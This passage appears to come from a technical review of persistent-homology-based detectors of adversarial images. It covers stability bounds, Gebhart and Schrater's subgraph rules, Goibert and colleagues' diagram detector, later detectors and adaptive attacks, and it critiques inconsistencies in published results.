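Even so, a guarantee in both directions is unusual. *Topological Clustering via Sliced Wasserstien Kernels* (2026) described the sliced Wasserstein kernel as the only kernel for persistence diagrams with both guarantees proven. Uribe Castañeda and Petrache have since added another, which reflects points across the diagonal instead of projecting them onto it. They also showed that the order-2 version of the sliced distance, which squares the differences, doesn't give a valid kernel for every σ. On their benchmark, the order-2 version was still about one percentage point more accurate than the valid kernels, which reached about 85%.

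### Stability

Small changes in the edge weights cause only small changes in the diagram. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005) proved this in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams* for a broad class of functions on topological spaces. For two sets of weights w and w′ on the same graph G, the theorem states that

d∞(D(G, w), D(G, w′)) ≤ max |w(e) − w′(e)|,

where the maximum is over all edges e.

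The theorem holds for both ways of assigning birth values. If a neuron appears with its first edge, its birth value is the weight of its heaviest edge, which can't change by more than the largest change in any edge. The same limit applies to the weight of the lightest edge, where surviving components die. In the example, the largest change is 0.75, in a → p, so the bottleneck distance can be at most 0.75. It is 0.25 when neurons appear with their first edge and 0.75 when all neurons are present from the start.

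Stability also implies that a point can move to the diagonal only if some edge weight changes by at least half the point's lifetime. The point (2.5, 2) has a lifetime of 0.5, and it disappears if x₂ → b falls to 2.25 and x₂ → a rises to 2.25. A component with a long lifetime is therefore hard to erase, but it doesn't necessarily matter to the classification. In the example, the winning output p has no lifetime.

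When an attacker changes pixels, the graph's edge weights change too. Lacombe and colleagues bound this effect layer by layer. For each layer, they add up the absolute weights of the connections into each neuron and take the largest sum. If the activation function never enlarges differences, as with ReLU, the largest change in activation can grow by at most this factor from one layer to the next. Multiplying the factors gives a bound on how much the edge weights can change, and thus on how far the diagram can move.

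In the example, the largest sums are 3 + 1 = 4 for neuron a and 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 for output p. The attack changed the inputs by at most 0.2, so the diagram could move by at most 4 × 1.7 × 0.2 = 1.36. A small perturbation can therefore move the diagram far only if the network amplifies it.

For a real network, the bound is usually too loose to be informative. If a neuron has 25,088 incoming connections with an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to about 250, so this layer alone allows a 250-fold amplification. Lacombe and colleagues don't regard a large bound as a defect, because a monitor has to react when inputs differ.

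However, the stability theorem sets no minimum on how much the diagram changes. An adversarial input must shift the output scores enough to change the label, but it may barely change the diagram, so the theorem can't show that a detector will work.

Goibert and colleagues argue that diagrams are robust to random noise but can change greatly under adversarial noise. The theorem applies equally to both, since it depends only on the size of the edge changes. If adversarial noise moves the diagram farther than random noise of the same size, either the network must amplify it more or its changes must fall on edges that matter more to the diagram.

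### When selecting edges breaks stability

The theorem assumes that both inputs have the same graph. Goibert and colleagues select a fixed set of edges, which satisfies this assumption. Gebhart and Schrater select the heaviest edges in each layer, which may violate it because a tiny change in the input can replace one edge with another.

Suppose a detector keeps the two heaviest edges in each layer of the example network. Near the input (1, 3), the edge x₂ → b is the heaviest in its layer, at 3.75. The edges x₁ → a and x₂ → a both weigh about 3, and the detector keeps whichever is heavier. If that is x₁ → a, then x₁ and a form a separate component, and the diagram contains the points (3.75, 0.85) and (3, 0.85), to within rounding. If it is x₂ → a, then a joins the component of x₂ and b, and (3, 0.85) disappears. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is about 1.08, half the lifetime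 of the lost point, however small the change in the input.

Such jumps might help a detector by exposing a small perturbation, but they could also harm it by separating two clean inputs that are nearly identical.

### What a diagram leaves out

Different subgraphs can produce the same diagram. In a network with only two connections, x₁ → p and x₂ → q, both of weight 1, the input (2, 1) makes p the larger output and the input (1, 2) makes q the larger output. Both graphs have one edge of weight 2 and a separate edge of weight 1, so their diagrams are identical. If an attack redirects the computation from one set of neurons to another with similar weights, the diagram may not reveal it.

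A detector can partly avoid this by recording the neurons and edges behind each point. Gebhart and colleagues argue that these subgraphs are nearly always unique, because trained weights are almost never equal. But a convolution applies the same weight at many positions, so pixels of equal brightness can produce edges of exactly equal weight. The algorithm then chooses arbitrarily among the tied edges, which doesn't affect the spanning-tree weights but may change the subgraph.

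The diagram also depends on the arbitrary scale of the edges into each neuron. Multiplying both weights into neuron a by 10 and dividing both weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For the clean input, however, x₁ → a now weighs 30 and x₂ → a weighs 20. The neuron x₂ therefore joins the component of x₁ and a at 20, before the edge x₂ → b enters at 2.5 and adds b to the same component. The point (2.5, 2) disappears and only (30, 0.4) remains.

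Rieck and colleagues, who study graphs built from trained weights alone, divide every weight by the largest one. This removes the effect of rescaling the whole network equally, but not of rescaling a single neuron. In the example, the same division gives spanning-tree weights of 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.6 and 0.5 in the original network, and 1, 0.67, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 in the rescaled one.

This is a serious problem for comparing the diagrams of two networks, since they may differ only because of scale. A detector compares inputs to one fixed network, so its diagrams share the same scale and can be compared. The scale still affects which changes count most. In the rescaled network, the bottleneck distance between the clean and adversarial inputs' diagrams is 3 instead of 0.25, and it comes entirely from the edge x₁ → a.

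## Four detection rules based on persistent subgraphs

Gebhart and Schrater were the first to test activation graphs for detection. In 2017, they tried four rules on a small network that classified MNIST digits. None of the rules compares persistence diagrams, because the diagrams tended to depend more on the image than on the label the network assigned. In one example, an attack altered a 1 so that the network classified it as a 7, but the diagram still resembled that of the original 1. An altered 7 had a clearly different diagram from the real 1, although the network classified both as 1s.

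Gebhart and Schrater expected an altered image of a 1 to keep activating much of the structure that the network normally uses for a 1, even when the network classified it as a 7. This suggests checking whether an input's activation graph is consistent with its predicted label. Two different sets of neurons can produce the same persistence diagram, so the rules use the neurons and edges behind the diagram's points.

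### The persistent subgraph

The detector first keeps the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer, which leaves at most about 263,000 edges in this network. Nearly all of them are in the large fully connected layer, and only about 100 lead to the ten outputs. The detector then computes the connected components and their lifetimes and keeps every component whose lifetime exceeds a threshold λ. The neurons and edges of these components form the persistent subgraph.

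For the clean input in the eight-edge network, the two components have lifetimes of 2.6 and 0.5. A threshold of λ = 1 keeps only the first, and λ = 0.4 keeps both. Raising λ can only remove components from the subgraph.

### The network and the images

The three-layer network classified 98.7% of MNIST images correctly. Gebhart and Schrater sampled 1,000 clean images, using 550 to set up the rules and 450 for testing. To make the adversarial inputs, they ran a targeted C&W attack on each of 50 images nine times, once for every wrong digit. They did this at κ = 0 and again at κ = 20, a setting that makes the network more confident in the wrong label. Each test combined the 450 clean images with one of these sets of 450 adversarial inputs.

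### Two rules that match neurons

Maximum node matching starts with a list of neurons for each digit. The list Vᵢ contains every neuron that appears in the persistent subgraph of at least one training image of digit i, and each neuron v has a value rᵢ(v) that reflects how often it appears. For a new input with subgraph G, the similarity to digit i is

sᵢ(G) = (1/|Vᵢ|) Σ rᵢ(v),

where the sum covers the neurons in G, and neurons missing from the list count as zero. The rule flags the input if the digit with the highest similarity differs from the network's label.

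In effect, this is a second classifier, trained on about 55 images per digit. It produces a false positive when it mislabels a clean image that the network labels correctly.

The formula tends to give larger subgraphs higher scores. Da Dalt (2021), in a bachelor's thesis that shares the paper's title, points out that the formula does not penalize neurons that are unusual for a digit. If the list for 0 has two neurons with values 40 and 10, a subgraph containing only the first scores 20. A subgraph containing both neurons scores 25, even if it also contains a thousand neurons that no training image of a 0 activated. A subgraph with every neuron in the network would get the highest possible score for all ten digits.

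Average node matching exploits this. Gebhart and Schrater had noticed that adversarial inputs generally scored higher than clean ones for every digit, so the second rule averages the ten similarities into one number, s_avg. It flags an input if

s_avg(G) > μ + σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s_avg over clean images held out from the training set. Da Dalt notes that the paper gives no reason for holding these images out. A likely one is that every neuron in a training image's subgraph is on its digit's list by construction, so the training images would score too high.

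If the scores followed a bell curve, this limit would flag about 16% of clean inputs. In the tests it flagged between 10% and 13%.

### Two rules that measure edges

Average edge weight ignores the digits altogether. Gebhart and Schrater observed that edges in the persistent subgraphs of adversarial inputs were lighter on average, and that this average varied less. Their score is

r_avg(G) = (1/|E|) Σ (ω − φ(e)),

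where E is the set of edges in the subgraph, φ(e) is the weight of edge e and ω is the heaviest weight in the input's graph. Subtracting from ω turns light edges into large values, so the rule flags an input if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the training images.

The subtraction also makes the score depend on a single edge, the heaviest one. Across all eight edges of the example network, the attack lowers the average weight from 1.54 to 1.45, which by itself would raise the score. But it also lowers the heaviest weight from 3 to 2.75, so the score falls from 1.46 to 1.30.

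Edge counting is the simplest rule. It flags an input if

|E| > m + p,

where m is the median number of edges in the training images' subgraphs and p is a high percentile of the same numbers. If the median were 40 and the 90th percentile 100, the limit would be 140. Adding the two makes the rule stricter about raising an alarm than the percentile alone. At the 90th percentile it flagged 4% of the clean test images, where a limit of p would flag about 10%.

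The rule is based on Gebhart and Schrater's observation that adversarial inputs produced more long-lived components, and therefore many more edges, than clean ones. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that the attack's optimization might favor such components across several classes.

### Results

The accuracies below are for the 900 test inputs, half of them adversarial. A rule that flagged nothing would score 50%.

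| κ | λ | Maximum node matching | Average node matching | Average edge weight | Edge counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.3% | 88.5% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 78.6% | 47.8% | 93.1% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 85.8% | 47.6% | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 86.4% | 48.1% | 78.8% | not reported |
| 20 | 0.1 | 92.5% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 85.4% | 46.4% | 86.5% | not reported |

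Edge counting did best against both attacks. At κ = 0, it flagged 18 clean images and missed 10 adversarial inputs. At κ = 20, it flagged 14 clean images and missed no adversarial inputs. The 98% in the paper's abstract is the κ = 20 result, so it applies only to the high-confidence attack. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024), a thesis on related methods, repeats the figure without that qualification.

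Gebhart and Schrater concluded that the rules generally work better when the attack distorts the image more. All four rules fit this pattern at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.001 both node-matching rules did slightly worse against the stronger distortion.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Maximum node matching at λ = 0.1 has 235 false positives in the κ = 0 test and 61 in the κ = 20 test. The clean images and the rule should be the same in both tests, so changing the attack shouldn't change the number of false positives. With 235 false positives, the accuracy at κ = 20 would be 73.2% instead of 92.5%. Two other entries look like mistakes. For average edge weight at κ = 0 and λ = 0.001, the false positives and misses match the reported F1-score (a measure that combines the two kinds of error) only if they are swapped. For edge counting at λ = 0.01, the paper reports 168 misses, but the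 reported accuracy requires 186.

### Choosing the lifetime threshold

The accuracy of average node matching depends heavily on the threshold λ. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 47.8%. At the lower threshold, it caught only 32 of the 450 adversarial inputs and flagged 52 clean ones. The same change reduced the accuracy of edge counting by 15 percentage points, almost entirely because it missed more adversarial inputs. According to Gebhart and Schrater, the difference in edge counts appears only near λ = 0.1.

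The best λ at κ = 0 also varies between rules: 0.1 for average node matching and edge counting, 0.05 for average edge weight and 0.001 for maximum node matching. The paper takes these values from the test results rather than from a separate set of images. Edge counting's lead over the other rules is too large to be explained by luck in picking among a few settings. The more serious problem is that, in practice, a defender would need examples of the attack to choose λ. Clean images are enough to compute the means, medians and percentiles, but they don't show which λ separates them from adversarial images.

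Nor could the defender simply copy 0.1 to another network, because lifetimes depend on the arbitrary scale of its weights.

The percentile used in edge counting also differs between the two attacks, but this matters less. It is the 90th at κ = 0 and the 95th at κ = 20. Using the 90th percentile at κ = 20 would lower the limit, so the rule would still miss no adversarial inputs. It would presumably flag the same 18 clean images as before, giving an accuracy of 98.0%, so the same percentile could have been used for both attacks.

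### Fifty images and one attack

The 450 adversarial inputs in each set are nine versions of each of 50 images, so they are not independent. Zero misses among 450 independent inputs would put the true miss rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. If all nine versions of an image tend to be caught or missed together, the result is closer to zero misses among 50, and the limit rises to about 6%, which is still good.

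The narrow choice of attack is a bigger limitation. Gebhart and Schrater tested only the L2 version of C&W, on one network and one dataset, and did not compare their rules with any other detector. They thought a different distance measure would probably make little difference, and they could not think of a white-box attack that would do much harm to the rules, but they tested neither belief.

They expected the method to fail on a network that was undertrained or had memorized its training data, because it would lack the robust internal structures that the detector relies on. They also doubted that these rules would carry over well to CIFAR, because of the computation required. They cite evidence that attacks on CIFAR need less distortion than attacks on MNIST, which is another reason for doubt, since their rules did best when distortion was high.

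### Gaps in the definitions

The paper doesn't give enough detail to repeat the experiment without guessing. Da Dalt, who set out the method in more careful mathematical terms, lists several gaps. The most consequential gap is that the paper doesn't define which edges belong to a component. Components grow as lighter edges are added, so the edges in a component depend on when they are counted. In the eight-edge network, the component that survives to the end starts as the single edge x₁ → a and finishes with all eight edges. Da Dalt assumes that the subgraph consists of the neurons and edges that started the component. Under that assumption, counting edges would be largely the same as counting components.

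The values in maximum node matching are also unclear. The paper ranks neurons by how often they appear, but doesn't specify whether the most common neuron gets the highest number or the lowest. The rule makes sense only if the most common neuron gets the highest. Da Dalt uses the number of appearances instead of the rank.

Gebhart and Schrater also leave unclear when each component is born, and the two possible readings would select very different neurons. They describe their filtration as a Rips complex, in which all the points are present from the start and edges join them in order of distance. They define the distance along an edge as ω − φ(e). Taken literally, this gives every component the same birth value, ω, and the neurons that join last, through the lightest edges, get long lifetimes. In the clean example, output p would have a lifetime of 1.5, longer than any other component except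 the one that survives. If each neuron instead arrives with its first edge, as in their 2019 paper, p has no lifetime.

The edge count for clean inputs reportedly drops to zero for λ above 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with either reading. The oldest component lasts from the heaviest edge to the lightest, so it should stay in the subgraph until λ exceeds the whole range of weights. Either that range was only about 0.1, or the program left this component out. Checking the published code may settle such questions.

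Da Dalt's thesis reprints the 2017 results without running the experiment again, so it provides no independent evidence for them.

### Computing cost

Gebhart and Schrater called the amount of computation the main drawback of their method. Every input needs a separate persistent homology calculation on a graph whose size they put at tens to hundreds of thousands, even after the detector discards 99% of the edges. They gave no running times, but timings that Lacombe and colleagues later measured for a single layer suggest that loading and processing 263,000 edges would take less than a second on a laptop, which is tolerable for one image but slow for a system that handles thousands per second.

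They also warned that node matching might become intractable with thousands of classes, because the detector compares each subgraph with every class's list. This seems too pessimistic for a network of this size. Looking up 27,000 neurons in 1,000 lists takes 27 million simple operations, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Matching edges instead of neurons would take more computation, and it was consistently less accurate when they tried it.

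### Work since 2017

No one appears to have published a replication of the four rules. The closest work is the 2019 paper by Gebhart and colleagues, who studied persistent subgraphs again but didn't retest the rules. They compared each adversarial input with the clean image it came from. In an AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial inputs had more edges in their subgraphs than the originals did, and in two four-layer networks the figures were 100% and 89%. These results support the observation behind edge counting and extend it to color images, but they provide little evidence about detection accuracy because a detector never sees the original image.

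Lacombe et al. and Yeh and Yang also used activation graphs, but to detect inputs unlike the training data rather than adversarial inputs. They based their scores on persistence diagrams instead of subgraphs.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also builds one graph per input, but without persistent homology. It keeps neurons or channels whose activation passes a threshold, attaches summary statistics to each, and trains a graph neural network to separate clean graphs from adversarial ones. On a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, the detector classified 96.75% to 99% of test graphs correctly when trained and tested on the same attack. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the 8/255 limit common in CIFAR-10 research, which probably made them easier to detect. The results also can't be compared directly with those from 2017, because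 this detector learns from hundreds of adversarial examples and Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't test the older rules alongside it.

Goibert and colleagues cite the 2017 paper but don't use its rules as baselines. They say the 2019 subgraph method inspired them, but object that it is too slow for larger networks and that there are too many possible ways to turn a subgraph into useful features. Their detector compares the persistence diagrams directly instead of using subgraphs.

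## A detector based on whole diagrams of under-optimized edges

At a 2022 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Goibert and colleagues presented a detector that compares entire persistence diagrams. It flags an input whose diagram is unlike those of clean inputs, regardless of the label the network assigned. The experiments used small networks and attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, which is an easier test than most new detectors now undergo.

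### From one image to one score

The detector processes each input in five steps:

1. Run the network and store the activations.
2. Compute the edge weights |w h| for a fixed list of under-optimized edges, which depends only on the network.
3. Add these edges from heaviest to lightest and record the H0 diagram.
4. Compute the sliced Wasserstein distance SW from this diagram to the stored diagrams of training inputs, averaging over 50 directions.
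5. Convert the distances into similarities and give them to a support vector machine (SVM), which outputs one score.

Goibert and colleagues checked the number of directions by trying others, such as 100, and found that 50 gave a good enough approximation.

For a diagram D and training diagrams D₁, …, Dₙ, the score is

s(D) = Σ αᵢ exp(−SW(D, Dᵢ)/2σ²) − ρ.

In the main experiments, all the training diagrams come from clean inputs, so the detector is a one-class SVM. Training chooses the non-negative weights αᵢ and the offset ρ so that most clean diagrams score above zero. A diagram's similarity to a stored one is 0.37 at distance 2σ² and below 0.01 at 10σ². An input whose diagram is far from every stored one therefore scores close to −ρ, the lowest possible value, and the detector flags it.

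If attack examples are available, an ordinary two-class SVM can use them. It gives their diagrams negative weights, so an input scores lower if its diagram resembles that of a known adversarial input.

Training a detector on clean data alone works only if clean diagrams are similar to one another and adversarial diagrams differ from them. Goibert and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that sorts 3 by 3 images into two classes. The points in clean diagrams from both classes fell in the same two small regions, while PGD at ε = 0.1 produced more scattered points. However, the clean pixels had a standard deviation of only 0.05 around their class averages, so the attack could shift every pixel by two standard deviations. Many of the adversarial inputs would probably look unusual from their pixels alone.

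The paper doesn't specify how it treats components that never merge. These have an infinite death value, which the sliced distance can't handle, so the program must either drop these points or give them a finite value. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the published code to see which.

### Networks and settings

The experiments used two LeNets, which are small convolutional networks of a 1990s design, and two ResNets:

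| Images | Network | Edges kept | Layers in the graph | Neighbors used by LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 2.5% | all | 20 of 250 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 5% | all | 5 of 250 |
| SVHN | ResNet | 27.5% | last convolutional and linear | 7 or 8 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 30% | last convolutional and linear | 5 of 50 |

The Mahalanobis detector used the last two linear layers of each LeNet and the last layer of each of the four blocks in a ResNet. On the ResNets, it therefore used earlier layers that the topological detector did not. Goibert and colleagues replaced the logistic regression in both rival detectors with an SVM so that all the methods could be trained on clean data only.

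They chose the settings for every method by cross-validation. Ranking settings by detection performance requires adversarial inputs, so the choice presumably depended on the attacks even when the SVM trained only on clean data. The same is true of the other methods, so this doesn't obviously favor the topological detector. But a defender facing an unfamiliar attack could not tune the settings this way and might get lower AUCs.

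### Attacks and test images

The PGD attack took 50 steps of size 2ε/50, starting at the clean image instead of a random point nearby. C&W used 15 rounds of binary search to find its constant c and 50 steps to optimize its objective. Goibert and colleagues also used the Boundary attack and, for the two LeNets, transferred attacks.

The limit ε doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. According to Goibert and colleagues, the code behind Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis results used ε for the size of a single PGD step, so the total perturbation could be many times larger than ε. This made those attacks easier to detect, which is another reason the Mahalanobis detector looks weaker in the 2022 comparison than in the paper that introduced it.

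The test sets contained only adversarial inputs that had fooled the network, and the clean inputs came from other images. This prevents the SVM from comparing an image with its own altered copy, but it may also bias the results. A weak attack succeeds mostly on images that the network was already close to misclassifying, so part of the AUC may come from recognizing borderline images, altered or not. Running the detector on the unaltered originals of the adversarial inputs would show how large this effect is.

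### Results on the four datasets

With training on clean inputs only, the topological detector had a higher AUC than LID and Mahalanobis against PGD, C&W and Boundary attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Goibert and colleagues describe the results on CIFAR-10 as similar. The topological detector also did better on the transferred attacks. Simpler detectors that use the raw edge weights or count the points in the diagram were competitive on the LeNets but not on harder tasks.

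The paper gives exact values for one case, PGD at ε = 0.01 on the SVHN ResNet. Brackets show 80% confidence intervals:

| Detector | AUC, clean data only | AUC, with attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 [0.851, 0.902] | 0.884 [0.858, 0.910] |
| LID | 0.776 [0.744, 0.817] | 0.835 [0.799, 0.870] |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 [0.664, 0.748] | 0.772 [0.737, 0.811] |

Training with attack examples improved the two other detectors by about 0.06 but the topological detector by only 0.011. When the detectors are trained only on clean inputs, which Goibert and colleagues consider the better test, their method has a clear advantage here. With attack examples, its lead over LID shrinks from 0.097 to 0.049, and the intervals for the two methods overlap slightly.

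The intervals are wider than their label implies. Goibert and colleagues drew 100 random samples of the test inputs, each half the size of the full set. AUC estimates from these samples vary more than estimates from the full set, by a factor of about √2, so the intervals cover the true value about 93% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. They don't account for how much the AUC would change if someone retrained the network or the detector.

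A detector with an AUC of 0.873 still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs formed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about half of the adversarial inputs while flagging 5% of clean ones. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch about a quarter. Under the same assumption, LID, with an AUC of 0.776, would catch 28% at a 5% false positive rate.

### CIFAR-100

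The detector did worse on CIFAR-100, where Goibert and colleagues used a 32-layer ResNet and adapted the detector's settings to each attack. The detector still clearly beat LID against PGD. But against C&W and Boundary, both detectors could barely tell clean inputs from adversarial ones, and LID's slight lead was not significant.

Goibert and colleagues had expected adversarial inputs to be harder to detect with 100 classes than with ten, possibly because the nearest wrong class tends to be closer, so attacks that minimize the perturbation can succeed with a smaller change. If the edge weights also change less, the stability theorem puts a tighter limit on how far the diagram can move. The edges may also have been selected less well, because the selection used only the size of the final weights, without the initial ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it changed the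 number of classes, the network and the selection rule together.

The CIFAR-100 results for two of the three attacks contradict the paper's conclusion that its topological features help to identify adversarial inputs "regardless of the task complexity". The settings were adapted to each attack, so a detector with the same settings for all three would probably do no better.

### How cost grows with the fraction of edges

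Goibert and colleagues measured running time on the CIFAR-10 ResNet for different fractions of edges and found that it grew linearly with the fraction, as one would expect from the near-linear running time of the H0 algorithm.

Small fractions gave nearly the same AUC as larger ones against PGD at ε = 0.05, so the 30% used for CIFAR-10 in the main experiments is probably more than a practical detector needs, at least against that attack.

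Comparing diagrams adds to the computing time. With 1,000 training diagrams, training the SVM requires about 500,000 pairwise distances. At 50 directions per distance, the program must sort and match 25 million pairs of lists, for which Goibert and colleagues used parallel C++ code. Classifying a new input requires only one distance for each stored diagram with a nonzero weight. Keeping more edges doesn't necessarily slow these comparisons, because each off-diagonal point requires an edge between two new neurons, so a diagram can't have more such points than half the number of neurons.

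Later graph-based detectors may still be slow. In 2026, Ben Hmida and Khan's team reported two different times for extracting one graph from a 20-layer ResNet. Their text gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per image when images are processed in batches, but their table of measurements lists 16 to 21 seconds. They recommend the method mainly for offline analysis, which fits the slower figure.

### The objection to subgraphs

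Goibert and colleagues present their detector as an improvement on Gebhart and Schrater's 2019 subgraph method. Apart from speed and the difficulty of choosing features, their main objection to that method is that its subgraphs show a difference between clean and adversarial inputs without explaining it. Their own detector starts from a hypothesis about under-optimized edges, so it can at least be used to test whether those edges carry a useful signal.

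Goibert and colleagues' objection about speed is weaker. They point out that the 2019 experiments used networks of only three or four layers, although Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton added a larger, AlexNet-style network later that year. Goibert and colleagues handle ResNets by leaving most layers out of the graph. The subgraph method could do the same, so the comparison doesn't show that whole diagrams scale better than subgraphs.

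Leaving out layers also limits what the ResNet results can show. The hypothesis concerns the path an input takes through the whole network, but the graphs cover only the end of that path.

### How researchers test detectors now

CIFAR-10 is still the most common dataset for testing detectors, usually with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) on the perturbation. Recent studies often add harder images. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) also used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ResNets and a vision transformer. SVHN is still used, but none of these studies relies on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

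PGD and C&W remain standard attacks, and AutoAttack is now standard too. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these targets chosen wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square, changes random square patches and needs no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers.

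AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so a detector that catches its adversarial inputs may still fail against an adaptive attack. A widely used 2019 checklist for robustness tests includes both adaptive attacks and a varied set of attacks.

Researchers also increasingly report how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate, because a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, sets its threshold to flag about 2% of clean images.

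Some studies train a detector on one attack and test it on others to check whether it works on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD and tests on C&W, AutoAttack and two more attacks. Yun and colleagues, like Goibert and colleagues, use only clean data. They train small networks to reconstruct each middle layer's activations from those of the last middle layer. An input is suspicious if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

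### Scores against adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks, which target the detector itself, have changed what counts as a good score. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) ran such an attack on each of several detectors, using PGD at 8/255. Under attack, a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations had an AUC of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on SVHN, which means it usually rated adversarial inputs as more normal than clean ones.

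Their own detector is a second network, called a verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier. It learns to recover the correct labels of inputs designed to fool both networks. An input is suspicious if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. Under direct PGD attack, the AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on SVHN, but at a false positive rate of about 5%, more than half of the successful attacks went undetected. A C&W-style attack with an L2 limit evaded the verifier about 95% of the time on both datasets, probably because it was trained only on L-infinity attacks.

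The verifier's 0.81 on SVHN is lower than the 0.873 that Goibert and colleagues reported in 2022, but it came from a much harder test. Their PGD attack ignored the detector and had a limit of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. A larger limit often makes an attack easier to detect if the attacker ignores the detector, but it gives an attacker who also targets the detector more room to look normal.

Another approach, from Zhou, Tian and colleagues, tests whether the activations in a batch of incoming images are distributed differently from those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the test detected every batch of ten adversarial images made with PGD at 4/255, at a false alarm rate of 5%. An adaptive attack reduced the detection rate to 82%, but using 20 images per batch restored it to nearly 100%. Detection is harder when a batch also contains clean images. When only 20% of the images in a batch of 50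 were adversarial, and the attack was not adaptive, the test flagged 35% of batches.

Attacks like Boundary need many queries, so a defender can also look for suspicious sequences of similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) develops this idea and reports that an adaptive attack could evade its detector only by adding a lot of visible noise. Such a detector can't catch a transferred attack that arrives as a single query.

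Detectors still use graphs, but mostly without persistent homology. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) builds a graph with four vertices, one for each of four stages of the network, and trains a graph neural network to recognize adversarial inputs. Its final tests use only adaptive attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) applies simple classifiers, including an SVM, to 51 features of the image rather than to the network's activations.

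LID and Mahalanobis still serve as baselines, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026). The topological detector hasn't become a baseline. Neither Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier study nor Ben Hmida and Khan's team included it in their comparisons. Its 2022 lead over LID and Mahalanobis is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank among current detectors.

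## Variants for groups of inputs, transformers and image-text models

An activation graph has neurons as its vertices, and a detector can build one from a single input. Several later methods also use persistent homology but change what the vertices are. A method that uses whole inputs as vertices needs a group of them to form a shape it can measure, so it can evaluate only the group as a whole. A method that uses pieces of text as vertices needs only one prompt.

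### Correlations between neurons

A correlation graph, which joins neurons whose activations rise and fall together, needs many inputs to be reliable. With only two inputs, every correlation is exactly 1 or −1, provided both neurons change. Even with 25 inputs, two unrelated neurons typically show a correlation of about 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. Because the graph needs so many inputs, one adversarial input among them will hardly affect it.

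Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019) applied this network-wide view to adversarial attacks in *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?*. They proposed a definition of what it means for a network to learn, and used it both to explain how well a network generalizes to unseen inputs and to detect attacks. Measuring a set of inputs is natural for studying generalization, which is a property of the whole network, but less suited to detecting attacks, because a defender usually has to decide about one input.

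### Inputs as points in a cloud

Another approach uses the activations in one layer as coordinates, so that each input becomes a point and a set of inputs becomes a cloud. The usual filtration for a cloud, the Vietoris–Rips complex, joins two points once a growing threshold r reaches the distance between them and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. For example, four points at the corners of a unit square form a loop at r = 1, which disappears at r ≈ 1.41, when the diagonals are added and triangles fill the square. Loops in a cloud therefore have finite lifetimes, and H1 can carry information that it lacks in a layered activation graph.

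Liu (2026), in *Neural Network Adversarial Perturbation Analysis and Detection*, an undergraduate thesis, uses such clouds to detect attacks on image classifiers. The method splits the activation vectors from a late hidden layer into groups of 25, each either all clean or all adversarial. The distance between two vectors x and y is

1 − |corr(x, y)|,

where the correlation runs over the neurons in the layer. Doubling all the activations for one input leaves this distance unchanged. The program computes H0 and H1 for each group and turns each diagram into a persistence image: it places a small bell curve at every point, gives more weight to longer lifetimes, and adds up the curves on a grid of pixels. A support vector machine then classifies the group from the pixel values.

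Liu reports an AUC of about 0.95 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The share of groups that the detector flags varies a lot between attacks:

| Groups | Original detector | Extended detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| C&W | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 86.1% | 88.9% |
| PGD | 0% | 100% |

The original detector missed every PGD group, even though it was trained on inputs from C&W and the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step much as PGD does. The PGD inputs made the network completely confident in the wrong label, while the basic iterative method produced an average top probability of 0.79. PGD also raised the norm of the activation vectors in one layer from about 3,500 to 11,600. Checking the norm would probably have detected these inputs, but the correlation distance discards the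 norm.

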